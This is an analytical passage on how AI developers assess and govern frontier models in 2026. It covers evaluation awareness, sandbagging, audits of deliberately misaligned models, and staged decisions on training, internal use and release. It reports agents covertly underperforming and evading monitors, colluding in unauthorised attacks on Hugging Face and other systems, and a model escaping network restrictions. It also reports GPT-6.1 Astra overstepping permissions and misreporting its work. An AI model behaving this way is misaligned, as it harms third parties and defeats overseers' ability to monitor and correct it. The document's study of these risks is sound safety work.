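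Detection has not become easier with later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers instructed it to. Transformer quotes the system card's conclusion that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that the model was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. His concern is one researcher's suspicion, and OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which the company asked the model to evade monitoring.

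Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to be sandbagging, mainly because its scores on tests of covert ability fit a plausible trend across generations, which would be hard to fake. But Anthropic was surprised that the older Opus 4.6 did better on two of those tests. In one transcript from a test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers but submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

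Anthropic has also played auditing games with models that behave badly. It counts four exercises that tested its own audits, and its auditors succeeded in all but the latest. The details are more mixed:

| Models with a known flaw | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to be subtly misaligned | People identified the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to show odd behaviours | An automated auditor caught 7 of 10 |
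| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned through realistic training | The automated audit rated all four below comparison models, and a brief human review found serious deception in each |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine Anthropic | A person with an automated auditor found all three and cleared two harmless models |
| A model trained to put flaws into code only in conditions that the audit did not reproduce | The audit missed it |

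Anthropic worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find in only the first of these. The Sonnet 4.5 models were not explicitly trained to conceal what they were doing, so finding them is little evidence of whether auditors would find a model that does conceal it. One of the automated auditor's three misses involved passive underperformance on research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill.

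Anthropic thinks the failure in the latest exercise fits its existing view that an audit may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the situations the audit covers. Its monitoring of models in use detected the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors detected the data used to create that behaviour. These detections are good reasons to have protections besides the audit, but they don't make the audit more reliable.

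### How much a clean audit is worth

In a July 2026 analysis of reliability, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research defines the reliability of an assessment as the chance that it would catch a misaligned model, and argues that this chance has been poorly measured. Most published figures measure other things, such as how often the current model misbehaves or how often it mentions tests.

Anthropic's count of three successes in four exercises suggests a reliability of 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. Even that wide range depends on treating the exercises as a random sample of the ways a model could go wrong, but researchers chose each flaw.

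The effect of this uncertainty depends on how likely misalignment seemed before the audit. If that prior chance is *p*, the reliability is *r*, and an aligned model always passes, the chance that a model is misaligned after a clean audit is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

With two invented priors, this gives:

| Reliability of the audit | Chance of misalignment if the prior is 2% | Chance if the prior is 30% |
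|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 75% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

An audit's reliability matters much more to a developer that starts at 30% than to one that starts at 2%, which will end up with a low figure either way. Anthropic makes a similar argument in one of its replies. In April 2026, it had a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not give Mythos Preview coherent misaligned goals. Earlier models had shown no warning signs in heavy use, and checks of the training tasks had found none that seemed likely to reward seeking power. In research that deliberately produced misaligned models, small changes to normal training did not readily make models subtly or coherently misaligned.

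Anthropic gave this prior less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a much larger advance than earlier releases and the experiments had used a far weaker model. Combining the prior with the new audit also risks counting the same evidence twice. If the earlier models' clean record came partly from audits and monitoring that would have missed a careful model, the same flaw makes the prior too low and the new audit too weak.

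Anthropic also replies that Mythos Preview probably couldn't hide misaligned aims well enough to pass every part of the assessment. A coherently misaligned model would have to hide its aims in many different situations, including real work, and Anthropic's tests suggested that Mythos Preview lacked the skill to do this. This raises the assessment's estimated reliability for that model, but the estimate will fall as models get better at controlling what they write.

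By August, Anthropic was arguing that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. thezvi objects that it could undermine them quite a bit, and far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This seems to me the crux, because suppressing awareness in an aligned model will reveal little when there is little to reveal. A small effect in Mythos Preview therefore doesn't show that the effect would be small in a misaligned model.

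### What an evaluator can do

The obvious step is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now gives some tested models real tools, and sometimes copies of its internal code and actual user sessions, though it hasn't measured how much this helps. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks like these are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, but OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

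Reusing real conversations doesn't remove every clue that a model is being tested. Li and colleagues had models regenerate up to the last nine messages of real transcripts, and the original model's identity still affected the scores about as much as before. They recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. On some of the benchmarks they examined, three leading models averaged above 0.83 on a scale where 1 means every answer pointed to a test.

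For capability tests, Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on examples from the test itself. Their auditors struggled because they had to identify which models were cheating, but a developer setting safeguards usually doesn't need to know that. The developer can train the model on a few correct solutions, test it on different tasks from the same suite, and use the higher score, whether the increase comes from hidden ability or ordinary learning. This requires correct solutions, which may be impossible to supply for the hardest tasks. The method is also unsuitable for some tests. Anthropic avoided it when measuring how well Mythos Preview could keep a secret, because training directly on that task could have made the model unrealistically good at it.

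Records of real use are the best check on tests of behaviour, because they show what the model did, whatever it believed at the time. Anthropic relies on monitored use by its own staff as its main protection against evaluation awareness. Its monitoring found Mythos Preview being dishonest about overstepping its instructions, or making this harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million responses. Most tests would be too small to catch behaviour this rare. But staff mostly give the model ordinary work, so their records provide little evidence about extreme situations, and a new tool could bring out behaviour that nobody has seen.

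A developer can also set a limit on measured awareness, above which a clean result doesn't count. Suppose it runs 1,000 scenarios, sees no misbehaviour, and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. It needs 299 clean runs in which the model did not suspect a test, by the same calculation as for the invented laboratory's 60 failed attacks. The limit should therefore be awareness in about 70% of the runs. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the developer would need 598 such runs, and the limit would fall to about 40%.

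The limit has to include runs in which the model suspects a test but doesn't write that down. If 30% of 1,000 runs contain a written remark and another 29% show only internal signs, 410 runs remain, which is enough for the looser target but not the stricter one. In one of its audits, Anthropic chose the main case studies from transcripts with no written sign of awareness, and it admits that this precaution is far from enough.

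Dropping the runs in which the model suspects a test can also distort the remaining sample. In the tests of Mythos Preview, clear written awareness of being tested appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one telling the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and in scenarios designed to signal a test. If those runs are dropped, the rest might mostly cover mild situations, so the developer should apply the limit to each type of scenario separately. It should also avoid training the model to stop mentioning tests, because that would bring the measured rate under the limit without making the model less aware.

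## Deciding whether training, internal use and release may proceed

However carefully a developer corrects its results for evaluation awareness, some doubt remains. It must still decide whether to continue training the model, whether to let its own staff and systems use it, and whether to release it. The same model can be safe enough for one of these steps and too dangerous for another, because each step changes who has access to the model and which systems it can act on.

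| Decision | What changes | Main dangers | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | The model gains ability | The model breaks out of its sandbox, or a state steals the weights | Results from the latest checkpoint, a forecast, attacks on the sandbox, and proof that staff can stop the run |
| Allow internal use | The model gets access to company code, messages and the internet | It leaks data, gets around restrictions or sabotages research | Alignment tests, monitored use on a small scale, and limits on access |
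| Release | Strangers can use the model | People misuse it, or it takes harmful actions on customers' systems | Tests of the final copy, attacks on the public safeguards, and a working system for catching abuse |

Tests are least useful for deciding whether to continue training, because that decision concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer knows what the latest checkpoint can do but has to guess what another month of training will add, so it relies more on evidence about the systems around the model, such as whether the sandbox withstands attack. At release, the developer can test the finished model but has to guard against misuse by millions of people it doesn't know.

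OpenAI's 2025 framework already makes some of these distinctions for hacking. A model at the High level needs tight security while OpenAI develops it, safeguards against misalignment before staff use it on a large scale, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get it. The High level in biology has no separate requirement for internal use, presumably because OpenAI isn't worried that its own staff will make weapons.

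### Why early policies concentrated on release

The first safety policies covered training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found conditions for halting development as well as deployment. Developers typically planned tests during training and before and after deployment. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi praised the framework's 2023 version for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

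Most of the assessment was still due at release. Under version 2 of the framework, every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment, but OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk that early. In May 2026, the processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still applied to models the company had deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around oversight.

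This made sense for the models of the time, because most threat models involved an outsider who needed access, and a model that could not hack into a well-defended network could not break out of one either. Release also has a date, which makes it a convenient deadline, whereas pausing training leaves expensive computers idle. But the arrangement depended on the inability argument. Once models became good at hacking, a developer could no longer assume that nothing serious would happen before release.

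### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation with agents it had made less likely to refuse requests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some ran experiments that reduced their own chances of success to help the group. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than steal the answers.

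No one had asked the agents to attack a real company. They were trying to do well on a test, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run also gives a model a score to pursue.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out for a week. Another unreleased model had also played a key role, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. That gap may explain the delay.

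Other incidents came to light once people looked for them. Anthropic's review found the real-world attacks that Claude models had carried out during the company's own tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI discovered that its agents had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system, a service for distributing Ruby software and a German coding forum. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites. Given these delays in discovery, a developer's clean record may partly reflect limited monitoring.

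### Testing a model without its safeguards

The July agents had reduced safeguards for a good reason, since measuring a model's full ability requires that it rarely refuse. But testers remove the refusals before they know how capable the model is, so they may discover that it is a better hacker than they expected only after making it more likely to carry out attacks.

OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that the model was more dangerous during internal testing than it would have been if released with those safeguards.

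Testers can partly solve this problem by removing only the safeguards that hide the model's abilities. They have to remove refusals, but they can keep the sandbox. They can also keep a monitor, since one that only observes doesn't lower the score. If the monitor can also interrupt the model, it should do so only when the model leaves its assigned task. Testers can also start with short runs and few tools, and inspect the transcripts before allowing more. This takes longer and may miss an ability that appears only in long runs.

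Deciding how strong the sandbox must be is harder, because that depends on the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. A sandbox that survives has held against existing models, but the next model may be better at escaping. The company's September guidelines recommend attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from the current training run, after a safety analysis. The remaining uncertainty is then how much more capable the next checkpoint is, and that difference is usually small.

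OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This removes the easiest route to other people's systems, but it can make capability tests less accurate. OpenAI used web search when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to find the model's limits in biology, and a model tested offline may do worse than an attacker's copy with internet access. A model may also recognise an offline exercise as a test more easily. The developer also has to be right that the model is isolated, and Anthropic was wrong about this in its own incidents.

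### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI had to decide on training, internal use and release for GPT-6 Astra within a few weeks. It concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and said so publicly the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encrypted weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

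The training pauses overlapped with the response to Hugging Face. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning had included some training for Astra. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, four weeks after the night when it could not rule out the danger.

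The evidence on misuse was fairly concrete. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Refusals at this rate would not stop a persistent attacker. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed is

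1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59.

OpenAI therefore added classifiers that look for abuse across several conversations, applied stricter rules to suspicious accounts, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected testers.

The evidence on the model's own conduct was more mixed. In one OpenAI test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, found that it carried out an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Astra sometimes took actions after reasoning that they were out of bounds.

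These results are hard to reconcile. In OpenAI's test, Astra faced an explicit block, while the institute's hacking exercise gave it more room to stray. Yet some of the institute's runs included a clear rule that anything not listed was off limits, and Astra still broke it. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that it may have known it was in a simulation. Even so, whether a model is "most aligned" seems to depend a good deal on which situations the developer chooses to test.

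Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the model controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection against misaligned actions and monitoring as an additional one. The evidence for both probably comes partly from the model's written reasoning, so the two protections are less independent than they look.

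### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

Under the 2025 framework, when a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complies depends on what counts as halting development and specifying those safeguards and controls.

In OpenAI's favour, the rule doesn't require it to publish a new framework first. OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It described its new controls in August, and in its post of 1 September it said that safeguards for critical capabilities must robustly prevent malicious users from developing new attacks on hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain the model's own harmful actions. OpenAI also acted before it had confirmed the rating, though a narrower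 reading of the rule would have let it continue at full speed until then. The new controls were in place by the time it confirmed the rating.

The case against OpenAI is that it paused only the work that fell short of the new controls. Some Astra training and evaluation continued in August, though the rule has no exception for work done carefully. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so the precautions were due before anyone confirmed that the model had reached that level. The September post came four days after the large run had restarted. Outsiders learned what the safeguards were supposed to achieve on the same day that OpenAI declared them sufficient.

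OpenAI probably broke the wording of the promise. It did better on the promise's purpose, which was to keep a very dangerous model from developing further behind weak safeguards, because the riskiest training waited until the new requirements were in place. A total halt might have delayed the alignment research that OpenAI needed before it could continue. But outsiders can check a promise to halt much more easily than a promise to halt whatever OpenAI considers insufficiently protected. When OpenAI replaces the rule, it should say which kinds of work may continue.

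### Safety cases for training

OpenAI addresses the broader problem by requiring an argument for safety before training starts. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, called safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

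On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for such cases. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover internal use or release, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the technical part, staff check the training tasks and graders so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. They attack the sandbox, and any service the model can reach, before the model can. During the run, they measure how often the model recognises tests, and they don't continue training if the rate reaches a level set in advance. Automated graders must not see the model's written reasoning. Staff store the transcripts where nobody can edit them, which makes incidents easier to investigate.

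IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that reviewers of the safety case include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, since the company may have used the model to generate data or grade other models.

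Several vetoes are better than one, but the people who hold them will mostly read the same document, written by the team that wants to start the run. If the document omits a danger, all of them may miss it. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* proposes extending vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't concentrated at one level of management. thezvi also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt warns the developer without the harm of a successful one. Performance reviews could discourage such reports, though, if leaders come to see every reported incident as a mark against them.

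OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft maker can base its safety case on parts whose behaviour it understands, but each new level of AI capability may bring behaviour nobody has seen. thezvi doubts that even the complete list of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, because a list can cover only the dangers someone has thought of.

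### The September escape

Nine days before OpenAI published the guidelines, one of its research models had found a gap in the company's network restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. This time the monitoring flagged the behaviour, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it ought to stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, its second such pause in three months. It resumed on 1 October.

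The guideline about unanswered alerts would not have helped, because someone had answered this one. In August, OpenAI had adopted a better rule for the most serious alerts: staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert qualified, they should have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut a research job off from its model within 35 seconds. Each time a job requests output, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission, so the cutoff works even if the job's code ignores an order to stop. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Within six weeks, then, OpenAI had made at least part of its aspiration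 a condition for running a job.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity, and staff may then take another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model could have an hour before anything stops it. An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first browser attack, but long for a model that has already found a security gap.

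### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's November account of its procedures extends the idea from training to a model's whole life cycle. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. At each review, the company asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

OpenAI changes which protections it relies on as a model moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on the sandbox and monitoring. Once employees use the model, they may connect it to the internet, Slack and the company's code, and the sandbox no longer offers much protection. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, limits in the surrounding systems and live monitoring, especially for leaks of sensitive data, according to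 IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

A mistake about alignment therefore starts to matter most when a model enters internal use, which used to be the step with the fewest formal checks. Since Astra, OpenAI has had an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. But the governance is looser than the stages suggest, because the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and OpenAI has not explained when the group must do so.

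### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned for October. In alignment tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more often, by continuing without permission or using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

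Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. The two changes may be connected, because a model that learns to push through obstacles will sometimes treat a missing permission as another obstacle. If they are connected, a developer that trains for persistence should expect this failure to return. Jain described the balance as difficult to find.

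The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. OpenAI acted on how the model behaved, without a capability threshold forcing the decision. But the decision was easier than some others will be. OpenAI already had a recent model on sale, and customers dislike an agent that misreports its work, so commercial interest and safety largely favoured the same choice. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. A harder case would be a model that customers love but that fails a test for rare, severe behaviour and no other test.

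OpenAI plans to keep the same base model, find the cause of the problem and train new versions with different rewards. This is cheaper than discarding the model, but if staff repeat the training until a version passes, they may select one that does well on those particular tests. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five independent bad versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. OpenAI can reduce this risk by hiding some tests from the people who adjust the training.

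### Anthropic's waiting periods

Anthropic places its main delay before training. It also reviews a new model before its staff use it widely, and waits 14 days before letting the model help build its successors.

The 14-day wait addresses a danger that release rules don't cover. A misaligned model that works on the next model's code or training data could pass on its flaws, and the developer might find them only after removing the original. OpenAI took one week to discover the attack on Hugging Face, so a two-week wait would have been long enough to catch it. It would not be long enough for problems like Anthropic's incidents, which the company found only when it searched its old transcripts.

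If a model generation takes six months, the 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time. If AI research speeds up until a generation takes four weeks, as in OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement, the same wait adds 50%, so the pressure to shorten it will be strongest when it is most useful.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, because it first wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment methods. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also assesses whether a significant new algorithm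 would make models harder to monitor before using it in training.

Delaying the start of pretraining is easier than halting it midway, because no run has to stop and nobody has to argue over an ambiguous test result. But before pretraining there is no new model to test, so Anthropic can judge only whether its safeguards are ready. The delay also doesn't stop reinforcement learning on existing models.

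### What delay costs

Safeguards cost money and take time even when training continues. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If the supply of computers is fixed, one sixth of the total goes to monitoring instead of the work. Astra's safeguards also block some legitimate efforts to find and repair security flaws, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This may leave agencies and businesses exposed to attackers who use other models.

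In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also takes the benefits of speed seriously, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still concludes that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Companies most often object that their rivals will gain. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, by Amodei's estimate. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The delay therefore matters much less in the race with China, although the argument about China usually carries more weight in politics.

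If a careful developer delays a model, a less careful one may build a dangerous model first, which could increase the overall risk. OpenAI's framework addresses this by allowing the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI admits the change publicly, and that it remains more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but two developers with such clauses could still respond to each other by weakening their safeguards in small steps.

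In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that when Anthropic races to stay at the frontier, it gives others a reason to race too. By the same logic, one company's restraint makes restraint easier for the next. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model on the market, was in a position to hold back its own next release.

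OpenAI complains that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It wants common standards so that the most careful company doesn't fall behind. Governments were initially unenthusiastic about a slowdown. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

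Most of this debate is about how a delay would hurt the developer and its customers, but the companies whose systems the agents attacked had no say in the decision to run the tests. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI treats reinforcement learning as something that must happen and incidents as something to minimize. He argues that OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee that the training won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. A model at the Critical level fails that condition because it might do far more damage than any company could cover, so the developer would need something much closer to Heelan's guarantee before it continued training.

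## Dividing the work and letting outsiders check it

OpenAI could give such a guarantee only if someone had put together everything its staff knew about the model. Outsiders would have little reason to believe it unless they could check the evidence themselves. Gathering that knowledge and letting outsiders check it both depend on how a developer divides the work: who builds the model, who tests it, who decides, and who may discuss it with outsiders.

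### One team or several

OpenAI founded the Preparedness team in 2023 to bring together the evidence on catastrophic risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cyber, and that OpenAI called this streamlining before it goes public. On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

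The two sides disagree about whether the team still exists, but neither disputes that OpenAI now divides the work by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February to lead the team, has stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Constantin points to the loss of a single team that had the whole picture.

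Specialists who sit with the researchers in their own field hear about new training methods early, know which tests are no longer useful, and can get a safeguard built without persuading another department. A central team is further from the research and can become a bottleneck when several models need testing at once. But it can apply the same standard of proof to every danger and notice patterns that no specialist would see.

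Suppose three separate teams test a new model's abilities in biology, hacking and AI research. Each gets a score so far below its forecast that bad luck would produce it one time in ten. Each team would probably dismiss its own result. But if the scores are independent, luck would produce all three only one time in a thousand. Anyone who saw them together would look for a common cause, such as a faulty helpful-only variant or a model that is sandbagging.

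OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could do this, since it reads the Capabilities Report no matter who writes it. But its members are company leaders reading a finished document, and three teams that each saw an unremarkable result may have left those results out of it.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is some evidence that dividing the work by subject is good enough. About a week after the reported change, the company warned that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, although much of the testing must have come earlier. Hacking is also the easiest danger for this arrangement to catch, because one person is responsible for it. Sandbagging and the ability to act alone for long periods affect every subject, and OpenAI named no lead for either in its reply. A developer could leave its specialists where they are and make a small central group responsible for what they share,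 such as helpful-only variants, scaffolds and the writing of the joint report.

### Who builds, who tests and who decides

Most frontier developers separate the people who test a model from those who build it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The builders want to release their model, so a tester who works for them has a reason to favor good results. Some developers also appoint reviewers to challenge the testers' methods and assumptions.

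The Forum also describes separating the testers from whoever makes the final decision, so that technical experts can weigh the evidence without pressure from the project. The decision-maker needs the authority to stop training or a release, and formal responsibility for any remaining risk. If several teams share that responsibility, nobody may end up accountable. OpenAI's September guidelines avoid this by making the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case, but those leaders then have to argue that their own run is safe.

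OpenAI has also brought the leadership of research and safety closer together. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over the departing safety head's role. Someone with both jobs can fix a safety problem quickly by changing how the company trains its models. But when a test threatens a research deadline, that person has to decide without a peer to argue the other side.

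As another protection, some developers write down their research questions, test procedures, scoring rules and statistical analysis before an assessment begins, which makes it harder to adjust the rules once they have seen a result. The Forum cautions that this can be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. For example, a variable name partly gave away the answer in OpenAI's protein-binding test, and a rigid plan would have required the company to keep counting the test. A reasonable compromise is to let testers change the plan as long as they record when and why, say whether they had already seen the scores, and report the results under both versions.

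However, testers can't be too separate from the training team, because they need its help to choose which runs to test. According to the Forum, the most useful leading indicators may also differ between runs, and testers who don't know how a model is being trained will struggle to choose them.

Separating the testers' interests from the training team's therefore matters more than limiting the information they share. Testers can read the training team's code and attend its meetings, as long as someone outside that team decides their pay, promotion and deadlines.

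### What testers may tell outsiders

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

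The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR as its only reason for firing him, and did so only verbally. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

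Most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. thezvi attributes this to OpenAI's track record, but that record is weak evidence about what these three people did. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone who explains an incident to investigators regularly handles sensitive material, and could break a vague rule while doing the job well.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may change what other employees are willing to say. Outside evaluators depend on insiders to tell them which questions are worth asking. If employees think one misjudged remark could get them fired, they will probably answer only what the evaluator asks. The three researchers raised this fear in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

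A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before each outside investigation, on what its contact person may share. It could also keep a record of the exchanges and have someone other than the contact person's manager judge any alleged breach. These rules would also protect the developer's secrets better than unwritten norms.

### What outside evaluators used to get

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three uses of outsiders: repeating the developer's tests or checking whether its evidence supports its conclusions (*confirmation*), applying their own methods (*robustness*), and providing expertise the developer lacks (*supplementation*). The Forum advises giving them only the minimum information necessary. This is workable for repeating a known test, but an assessor looking for unnoticed problems can't say in advance what information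 they will need.

Outside testers have usually had brief access to a nearly finished model. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

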